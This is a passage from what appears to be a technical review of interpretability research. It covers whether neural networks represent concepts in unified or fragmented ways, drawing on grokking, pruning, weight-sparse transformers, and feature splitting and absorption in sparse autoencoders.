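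Language models also differ from CPPNs in architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it has a built-in kind of sharing that a CPPN has to learn. Kumar and colleagues agree that such differences could reduce fracture or make it worse. The skulls therefore show that two networks with the same output can have very different internal structure, but we can't use them to estimate how common fracture is in language models.

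The other evidence that Sheppard and colleagues review is mixed. Researchers have found smooth, regular shapes in language models' activations for counts, days of the week and colours, which looks like good organisation. But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well when someone reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. The evidence may be mixed, they suggest, because representations become more unified for topics with plenty of training data. The drop in GPT-5's performance, like the models' other inconsistent answers, could also have causes unrelated to fracture.

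### The effect of depth and wiring

Later studies of these small networks have looked for conditions under which gradient descent does better. Sheppard and colleagues trained the butterfly network again and found the same disorder, then reduced it on some runs by adding a training penalty. They also cite a 2026 undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, to the pictures that a network's neurons form. Such a measure could quantify the erratic patterns that other studies judge by eye.

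The most detailed follow-up is by Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They began by noting that the two skull networks have the same layers, but the evolved one uses few of the possible connections and leaves the rest at zero, while the trained one can use them all. When they kept the evolved wiring, randomised the adjustable weights and trained the network by gradient descent, it developed partly organised patterns with a marked tendency towards left-right symmetry. This depended on the training settings, and the network never became as orderly as the original. Still, the result suggests that some of the evolved network's organisation comes from its wiring.

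They then looked for good wiring without evolution. Their method compares the patterns of all the neurons in a layer and randomly removes one neuron from each very similar pair, then trains the remaining network further and repeats. For the skull, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry.

It is not obvious why removing similar neurons should help with fracture. Doing so removes redundant copies, but in a fractured network one neuron may draw only the left eye and another only the right, and those two need not respond alike. Perhaps with less spare capacity, the network has to reuse the remaining neurons when training resumes.

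To measure the effect, Do and colleagues altered each non-zero weight, one at a time, and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. A network's score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard pruning methods, which removed as many weights but chose them differently, scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. The weakest version of the new method scored 0.05 on the skull and 0.07 on the other two, and versions with better optimisers scored higher. The choice of which weights to keep therefore matters more than the number kept.

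This score provides the count that the sweeps lacked, but it measures how well the picture survives damage, which is not quite the same as whether its two sides share weights. A weight with no effect at all would pass the test, and so would one that changed only the left eye.

Depth also affected the score. Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers around a reference depth, keeping everything else the same. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly on either side. The best depth differed between pictures, and more complex pictures, as judged by how poorly they compress as PNG files, tended to need more layers. But when Do and colleagues used this trend to predict the best depth for new pictures, they allowed a margin of six layers either way, which is wider than the range over which the score had risen and fallen. The prediction therefore narrows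 the range of depths to search, but a search is still needed to find the best one.

Their theoretical explanation is about counting solutions. Suppose that a picture consists of P basic parts and that the network has L layers of W neurons each. With too few layers, the network cannot combine the parts at all. With more neurons or layers than it needs, there are many more ways to spread each part over several neurons than to give each part its own. They derive an upper limit on the share of successful networks that are compositional:

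W! / ((W − P)! × W^(P(L−1)))

This limit shrinks as the network becomes deeper. With three or more layers, it also shrinks as the network becomes wider. With two layers, it grows with width, although Do and colleagues state that it shrinks. For three parts, the formula gives 56 per cent with six neurons per layer and 76 per cent with twelve. A shrinking limit can show only that orderly solutions are rare in large networks, not that they are common in small ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the limit. For the network with two layers of six neurons, the smallest suitable one for three parts, the paper's table gives 0.26 per cent instead of 56, while the text says that the share approaches 1.

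A small experiment supports the general idea better than the algebra does. Do and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of width and depth. Each network received a list of which of three striped patterns to include and had to draw their sum on an 8 by 8 grid. Neurons specialised in single patterns most often at the predicted width of six, and less often as the networks got wider. The effect of depth was less sharp than predicted, with the best results between two and four layers.

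These results support the claim that ordinary, densely connected networks tend towards fracture under gradient descent. They also weaken the case that only open-ended search can avoid it, since pruning and the right depth achieved some of the same organisation without anyone choosing pictures. It is unclear how far this extends. The method found only partial organisation in a scene with several objects, and the organisation broke down when Do and colleagues used the same pruning on one network trained to draw three different pictures. They attribute this to each picture needing a different depth, which leads the network to build similar parts again at several layers. This suggests that training on more pictures may not unify a network, although three is far fewer than the number Kumar and colleagues have in mind.

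## Training experiments that produce more unified representations

Networks sometimes learn a unified solution late in training, after fitting their data in another way. The best-studied case is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Most experiments on grokking use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. For any limit there are finitely many problems, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

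Sheppard and colleagues show a typical run, in which a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible problems. It answered at least 99 per cent of its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands of steps after that. It reached 99 per cent on those at about 79,000 steps.

The change is more gradual inside the network. Regular patterns were faintly visible in the activations and attention weights before the test score rose, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 when they reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition. They also suggested that grokking may include a cleanup period, when training removes memorised solutions that the general one has made unnecessary.

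Grokking is unification in the sense that one mechanism comes to handle every pair of numbers. Before grokking, training could change the network's answer to 9 + 5 without changing its answer to 9 + 6. Afterwards, a change to the shared mechanism affects both. But grokking replaces a table of memorised answers with a procedure, so it doesn't show that two working procedures would combine, such as one that already counts any number of bricks and another that already counts any number of apples.

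Kumar and colleagues leave open whether grokking could repair fractured representations. They note that grokking depends on the amount of data and the exact setting of *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so grokking may be uncommon in practice. The number of steps it needs also rises exponentially as the training set shrinks, which suggests that it would help least where examples are scarce.

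### Several circles for one sum

The general method that these networks learn has a simple geometry. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo a prime p. The trained networks arrange the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around circles, placing the number t at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps round because a full turn leads back to the start. The whole number k is the circle's frequency, which sets how far round the circle we move when t increases by one. If p is 59, there are 29 circles, and the random starting weights contain a faint version of each. These circles compete during training, and only three to five survive.

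Each circle includes every number and contributes to every sum, so none of them belongs to a particular context, although several circles for the same numbers may look like fragmentation. The network also needs several circles to add accurately. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one, the network could not add. With two circles its error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

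This is partly because neighbours on a circle of 59 numbers are only about six degrees apart, so one circle barely separates the right answer from the two numbers beside it. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually further apart on another, and only the right answer fits all the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this method as majority voting.

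A fourth or fifth circle looks more like a spare copy. Ding and colleagues found that more circles survived when the network had a longer vector for each number, and they call the extra ones redundant. When they trained without weight decay, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise. The number of circles gradually fell as they increased weight decay from zero. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* likewise finds that weight decay removes the frequencies that the final algorithm does not use.

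Which circles survive training depends partly on how strong they happen to be at the start. Across 10 sets of starting vectors with 50 runs each, a circle's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with its chance of surviving, and circles that Ding and colleagues strengthened well above the rest almost always survived. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses the separate question of why gradient descent finds circles at all. It objects that earlier theory assumed that circles matter, and tries to derive them from the training data.

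### A penalty for irregular activations

Sheppard and colleagues wanted gradient descent to favour general solutions earlier. Their penalty on the butterfly network comes from what they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO), a small autoencoder trained to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and then rebuild them. They reasoned that a network that applies one rule to every problem should have regular activations, which a small network can learn to compress. The activations of a network that has memorised each problem separately should be harder to compress.

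The organizer only loosely resembles a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder usually uses a large dictionary to describe a network that has already been trained. The organizer changes the main network during training and has to compress that network's activations through a bottleneck, which is two numbers wide in the arithmetic experiments.

At each training step, the main network processes a batch of problems. The organizer receives its activations, rescaled so that each neuron has an average of zero and a variance of one across the batch. Without this rescaling, the main network could reduce the penalty simply by making its activations smaller. The organizer compresses and rebuilds them, and the main network then adjusts its weights to reduce

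L_task + λ(t) L_aux.

L_task is the ordinary error on the problems. L_aux is the mean squared difference between the activations and the organizer's reconstruction of them, so reducing it pushes the main network towards activations that the organizer can compress. λ(t) is the strength of that push at step t. In the arithmetic experiments, λ was zero for the first 250 steps so that the network could begin to fit the data freely. It reached its full value at step 500 and stayed there.

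The organizer then updates its own weights using only the activations it already reconstructs best. In the arithmetic experiments, the share of activations it used fell to a tenth as training went on. If it learned from all the activations, the most irregular ones would dominate its updates. It would get better at reconstructing them, which would reduce the pressure on the main network to make them regular.

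A *component organizer* compresses one neuron's responses to all the problems in a batch, and a *layer organizer* compresses a whole layer's responses to one problem. Sheppard and colleagues call these intracomponent and intercomponent organizers, respectively. Either can compress attention weights instead of neuron responses.

### Results on division modulo 97

Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the z for which y × z and x leave the same remainder after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. There are 9,312 problems, because x can take 97 values and y can take 96, since y can't be zero.

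Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of these and tested it on the other half every 1,000 steps. They recorded the step at which it first got 99 per cent of the test half right. They ran each version with eight random seeds, for up to 150,000 steps with weight decay or 4 million without it. As controls, they used organizers that learned from all the activations and organizers that kept their random starting weights. The table gives the median number of steps to reach 99 per cent. All eight runs reached it unless a cell shows otherwise.

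| What the organizer compresses | Learns from best-fitted activations | Learns from all activations | Never learns | Learns from best-fitted activations, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | 79,000 | 92,000 | No median (1 of 8) |
| One attention link across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | No median (1 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
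| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |
| No organizer | 98,000 | – | – | 1,255,000 |

With weight decay, the best organizer cut the median number of steps to success from 98,000 to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same organizer cut it from 1.255 million to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never succeeded. Compressing a layer's attention took slightly longer, at 16,000 steps, but succeeded in every run. The component organizer for neurons failed in seven of eight runs without weight decay, although the network with no organizer eventually succeeded in every run.

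In every row, the organizer that learned selectively was faster than the one that learned from everything, which supports the argument for selective updates. But a random layer organizer for neurons, which never learned, still saved 57,000 of the 98,000 steps, compared with 67,000 for a trained one. Much of the benefit of the layer versions may therefore come from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, regardless of what the organizer has learned about their regularities. For single attention links, however, the random version stopped seven of eight runs from succeeding in time, so learning clearly mattered there.

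The speedups may look larger than they would be in practice for three reasons. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay of 0.03 partly because it made the plain transformer succeed reliably at around 100,000 steps. This baseline was convenient but not necessarily the fastest. They also tuned the organizers by trial and error. Finally, they measure the speedups in training steps of the main network, and each step takes more computation when they also train an organizer.

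### Compressibility and reuse

All eight plain networks in each setting also learned to divide, so the organizers changed how soon the rule appeared. The networks that learned it quickly may have ended up with a more unified mechanism than the slow ones, or with the same mechanism sooner. Faster learning is not enough to tell which happened, and other methods speed up learning without acting on the representations directly. Sheppard and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues that made grokking about 13.6 times faster, without weight decay, by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradients.

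The results suggest that pressure towards compressible activations favours a general rule over memorised answers. But a network can have compressible activations without reusing one mechanism. For example, it might have separate circuits for counting bricks and counting apples. If each neuron follows a simple pattern, a component organizer would put little pressure on these circuits to change. Conversely, a single mechanism that handles ten independent quantities at once can serve every context, but its activations will not fit through a bottleneck two numbers wide.

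Researchers could test for reuse directly by applying the criterion of correct change. They could retrain a finished network to give answers that are one too high, using only problems with even divisors, and measure how far the change carries over to odd divisors. Fuller carryover in networks trained with an organizer would be evidence of greater reuse.

The butterfly experiments come closer to showing reuse, because they reveal whether a neuron treats the two wings alike. The successful runs had more neurons with symmetric patterns than the network trained without an organizer. The component organizer produced many near-duplicate neurons, while the layer organizer produced many that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. But a neuron can also have a symmetric pattern because it adds together a left wing and a right wing that earlier neurons produced separately. Sweeping the weights, as Kumar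 and colleagues did with the Picbreeder networks, would help distinguish this from reuse.

The improvement also depended on the random seed, and with poorly chosen settings some networks drew the butterfly badly. Even the two featured successes drew its small body slightly less accurately than the plain network did, apparently in exchange for regularity.

It's unclear whether the method would work on a large language model. A component organizer needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems or 65,536 pixels but not for ordinary text. The layer version avoids this problem, but Sheppard and colleagues have tried it only on small networks, and their arithmetic experiments used sequences of fixed length.

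### Forcing most weights to zero

Limiting a network's connections is another way to discourage it from spreading a concept widely. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each update, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in the sparsest models.

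They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. The sparse models' circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing these circuits from the sparse models badly damaged performance, so the models relied on them.

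The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. At least in this task, the network represents the type of quotation mark in one clear location.

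A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An opening bracket activates three channels, which an attention head combines into one value and averages over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. If this estimate is high enough, a later head makes the model predict two brackets. Because all three channels respond to the same token and feed the same estimate, they are redundant rather than fragmented by context.

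The next layer also repeats much of the calculation, even though the model has very few connections. When Gao and colleagues replaced that layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the first layer's, the model's loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution.

The researchers predicted a mistake from how the circuit worked. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. Brackets in comments and brackets in lists evidently affect the same estimate. This sharing across contexts is unhelpful because Python ignores brackets in comments, and a good model would too.

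Gao and colleagues report that on more complex tasks, concepts were often still "smeared across a number of nodes" that also did other work, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that wider models might fix this, or that a little overlap might be an efficient way to compute.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full matrices. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger without adding non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that much of what the sparse models compute remains unexplained.

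Gao and colleagues also looked for the same concepts in ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate activations between them. When they changed the "quote type" channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. So an ordinary model can have a direction with the same function as one channel in a sparse model, although these tests don't show that the direction has that function in every context.

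### Whether the small circuits are real

The full model must use a small circuit for that circuit to show that a concept is in one place. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks about pronouns, but the advantage was weaker on a third task, about question marks.

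Drori then used the same search method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn.

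The search can also find the wrong circuit for a real task. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori searched using only sentences in which the two names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time in those cases, so it must have been using the first name.

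Drori points out that these results are a problem for the search method and provide little evidence about sparse training itself. They still weaken the evidence that sparse training gathers a concept into one place, because the search may have made some of the circuits look tidier than the models are.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A weight with a clear meaning in one task may therefore have the same role in several mechanisms or different roles in each.

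Limiting the number of active neurons has produced similarly compact circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, only eight of which could be active at a time. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons recovered at least 95 per cent of the probability that the full model gave its prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons. An ordinary model with the same loss needed only an eighth as many neurons.

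The sparse model's neurons were also easier to describe. GPT-4o-mini described each sampled neuron, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for the ordinary one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a compact MLP to imitate a sparse one, each neuron in the compact MLP mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons.

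However, each of these circuits explains a single prediction, so a small circuit doesn't show that the same neurons represent the concept in other predictions. The model has thousands of neurons but uses only eight at a time, which may even encourage fragmentation by leaving room for many specialized neurons. One of its neurons responds to loud sounds in general, but a model with separate neurons for loud bangs and loud voices could have equally small circuits and neurons that are just as easy to describe.

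## Why sparse autoencoders split one concept into many

Researchers can apply sparse autoencoders to ordinary language models that weren't trained to be sparse. But training an autoencoder can produce separate latents for three bricks and three apples, even if the model has a single direction for "three".

### The training objective

Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes an activation for each latent,

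zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + aⱼ),

where eⱼ is the latent's encoder direction, aⱼ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where dⱼ is the direction that latent j adds to the reconstruction and b is a fixed starting point. Training looks for the encoder, directions and offsets that minimise the average, over many inputs, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

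The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the total activation multiplied by λ, so training favors leaving most latents at zero. Each dⱼ must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty merely by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

For each input, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It minimises the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. A Batch TopK autoencoder applies the limit to a whole batch, so it can use more latents on some inputs than on others.

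Neither version of the sparse autoencoder's training objective depends on how the model uses its activations. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest loss will also match the concepts the model uses. This works in simple artificial data where concepts occur independently of one another, but many real concepts are correlated.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same strings. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encodes ASCII text, a pattern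 the researchers recognized only after decoding the strings. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

These narrower latents also predict different tokens. The digit latent gives less support to another digit next, which makes sense because the tokeniser would usually have merged two digits into one token. A broad latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose supports continuations such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning supports "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of fine-grained features, which small dictionaries summarise and larger ones gradually reveal.

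Splitting can also leave a broad latent in place that fails to respond to some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied it by asking Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a word. Each word's first letter is known, so they could check exactly where a latent should respond. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared the probe with the closest latent.

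One dictionary for layer 3 had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it activates with the share of S words it activates on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model could spell. A latent for "short" activated instead. That latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's S direction as the main one, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

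Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction. The model therefore seems to use the same S direction for "short" as for other S words, even though the dictionary divides the concept between two latents for this word.

The absorption rate measures how common this is. A word counts as absorbed if the probe identified its first letter correctly, none of the letter's own latents activated, and one other latent, slightly aligned with the probe's direction, affected the answer much more than any other latent did. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe got right. Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries.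 This rate is probably an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent responds weakly.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a benchmark version of this measure. For dictionaries of 65,536 latents with about 100 active at a time, the rate in Gemma-2-2B was 19 per cent with Batch TopK and 27 per cent with TopK. The rate also varied greatly between models. With Batch TopK, it was 15 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 0.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

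### The cost of a parent and a child

A short calculation shows why sparse autoencoders split one concept into many. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" with orthogonal unit vectors p and c. Every labrador is a dog, and 30 per cent of the texts about dogs are about labradors. The model's activation is p + c for labradors and p for other dogs.

A dictionary with the latents p and c matches the model exactly. Another has the latents p and (p + c)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the second direction a length of one. This dictionary can reconstruct a labrador text with its second latent alone, at an activation of √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

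| Latents | Activation for other dogs (70%) | Activation for labradors (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.30 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.12 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, but its "dog" latent does not activate on labradors, an effect called absorption. Absorption reduces the penalty by 0.59 for each labrador text, so it lowers the total penalty however rare labradors are. Training a TopK autoencoder also favors absorption, because the average number of active latents falls from 1.3 to 1, which leaves room within the limit on active latents to represent something else.

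The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the "dog" latent's encoder direction is p − c, its activation is 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors. Nor does training have to jump from one dictionary to the other. If the "labrador" latent takes over a fraction δ of the "dog" direction, the cost of a labrador text is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the directions, which makes the saving larger.

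In tests on artificial data with four known features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied, because the autoencoder still used the parent's latent for small corrections. In one case, that latent had an activation of 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1.

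Absorption depends on the child concept having its own direction, because a ReLU latent can only divide inputs with a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that one latent can pick out a concept only if the smallest convex region around its examples doesn't overlap the smallest convex region around all the others. If labradors were scattered among the other dogs, no single latent could respond to all dogs except labradors. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a TopK latent can be inactive because k others have higher scores, so a gap in a latent's activity isn't always absorption.

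Full splitting happens when the children cover every case of the parent. Suppose that every text about dogs names a breed, and that the dictionary has room for a latent for each breed. Using a separate "dog" latent would give every text a sparsity penalty of 2, while using latents that combine "dog" with a breed would give a penalty of 1.41. The separate "dog" latent is then unnecessary, and "dog" remains only as a component shared by the breeds' directions. A small dictionary doesn't have room for every breed, so one broad latent is often the best option. This explains why splitting increases with dictionary size.

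Combining concepts that merely occur together reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way. A latent for "three bricks" adds 1.41 to the penalty, while separate latents for "three" and "bricks" add 2. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle". Composition requires more latents, since ten numbers and ten kinds of object need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones. Still, a large enough dictionary could have one latent for "three bricks" and another for "three apples" even though the model has only one direction for "three", and this would look just like fragmentation by context.

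### Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary

The dog example compares two particular dictionaries, but in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (June 2026), Dorrell derived a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming how the data were generated. Under this condition, no latent may turn on only when another is already active.

To state it in symbols, we first rescale each latent's activation by subtracting its average and dividing by the size of the lowest value that results. For a latent that is sometimes off, the rescaled activation s is −1 when it is off, 0 at its average and positive above that. If θⱼₖ is the angle between the directions of latents j and k, the condition for each latent j is

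(−cos θⱼ₁, −cos θⱼ₂, …) ∈ convex hull of {(s₁, s₂, …) on inputs where zⱼ = 0}.

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. For a single pair of latents, j and k, the condition requires −cos θⱼₖ to lie within the range of latent k's rescaled activation while latent j is off.

Dorrell also applies this condition to dogs and labradors. When the "dog" latent is off, there are no labradors, so the "labrador" latent is always off too and its range is the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. The dictionary with p and c fails the condition because its directions are at right angles, which makes −cos θ equal to 0.

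The dictionary with absorption passes the test. Its directions are 45 degrees apart, so −cos θ is about −0.71. When the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent can range from −1 (off) to well above 0 (on), which includes −0.71. The same holds with the two latents reversed. The latents now represent mutually exclusive categories, "labradors" and "other dogs", which an optimal dictionary can keep. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category contains whatever the others leave out.

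Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary also distorts the "dog" latent. Dorrell derives a second condition, on what a dictionary may leave unexplained, which forces the "dog" latent to tilt towards the missing "labrador" direction, even if the directions for "dog" and "labrador" are at right angles in the model.

Dorrell concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". The absence of a general "dog" latent is therefore very weak evidence that the model has no general representation of dogs. By contrast, separate latents for independent concepts such as "three" and "bricks" meet the condition if each concept varies over its full range when the other is off. A dictionary with a latent for every combination may have a lower loss, but training won't necessarily reach it by small steps.

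Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Among 3,700 latents, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on text like the training data. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and most of these were hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so often that it was on whenever a latent for words such as "as" and "like" was. Because the condition can fail on real data, the absence of violations on text like the training data is more informative.

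The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet it and still not be optimal. The theory also describes an ideal L1 dictionary whose activations can take any values, whereas a real autoencoder has to compute them with its encoder.

### Why splitting doesn't stop

Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries suggests that, with enough latents, the dictionary that rebuilds inputs with the least total activation uses only one latent for each input. Suppose two latents are active on an input. A new latent pointing straight from the bias b to that input could rebuild it equally well with less total activation, just as walking straight across a field is shorter than following two of its sides. This casts doubt on Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that a dictionary of unlimited size would return the model's ideal set of features.

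Two inputs can share that latent only if they lie on the same ray, a straight line outwards from b. The widest useful dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray, except for inputs so close to b that the penalty λ outweighs the benefit of describing them. When Dorrell gave a dictionary 30 latents for cross-shaped data, it used only four, one for each arm.

The dog example has only two rays, one for labradors and one for other dogs. Real activations have many more because concepts combine in different strengths, so a larger dictionary can nearly always split concepts further. How far it splits a concept depends largely on the dictionary's size and on λ, neither of which is a property of the model.

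Even a variable represented along a single straight line can end up with two latents. Latents can't have negative activations, so a quantity that varies in both directions from b needs one latent for each direction. Dorrell uses this to explain why Sun and colleagues found that very active latents in Gemma 2 came in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared in an autoencoder that allowed negative activations.

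A curved representation needs many more latents. Suppose a model places the months around a circle centred on b, so that the angle represents the time of year. Four latents at right angles can rebuild any point on the circle, but a point midway between two of them has a sparsity penalty of 1.41 times its distance from the centre. With 12 evenly spaced latents, the worst-case penalty is 1.04 times that distance, and with 36 it is 1.004 times. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, so a wide dictionary covers the circle with latents that each respond to a narrow range of angles. A researcher would find separate latents for January, February and so on, but none for the time of year as a whole.

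The model's own representation could still be unified. It might move from any month to the next by the same rotation, in which case one change to that rotation would affect every month correctly. The circles in small networks trained on modular addition are a real example. For addition modulo 59, a wide dictionary could have 59 latents for numbers that all go through the same procedure. (The helix on which language models seem to place numbers raises the same problem.)

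### Dictionaries that keep the parent

Researchers have changed the objective in several ways to protect broad latents. Bussmann and colleagues use Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The first m₁ latents must rebuild the input by themselves, the first m₂ must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

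‖x − x̂₍m₁₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍m₂₎‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₍mₙ₎‖².

In the dog example, suppose the first group contains only the "dog" latent. On a labrador text, the squared error of the first reconstruction is 1 if the latent is active, because c is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Since labradors make up 30 per cent of the texts, leaving the latent inactive on them adds 0.3 to the average error but saves only 0.18λ in activation. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. This holds only when the "labrador" latent is in a later group. If both latents are in the same group, training still favours absorption as before.

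Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data in which each child feature occurred only with its parent. An ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, while a Matryoshka one recovered the true features with little overlap. They also found absorption in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

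Jin and colleagues attribute absorption to ordinary training objectives, which score each input separately. Their consistency training adds a penalty computed over a whole batch. The penalty pairs each latent with the one closest to it in direction. It sums each latent's squared activations over the batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two results. For 100 texts about dogs, the latents p and c give √100 + √30, or about 15.5. Full absorption gives √70 + √60, or about 16.1, so it now has the higher penalty.

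This total alone doesn't rule out partial absorption, because it is only 14.9 when the "labrador" latent absorbs half of the "dog" direction. But the penalty also multiplies the total by the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The penalty is therefore zero for p and c, which are at right angles, and positive as soon as one latent starts to absorb the other. Jin and colleagues' proof leaves out this weighting and needs an extra condition, which held for 88 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked.

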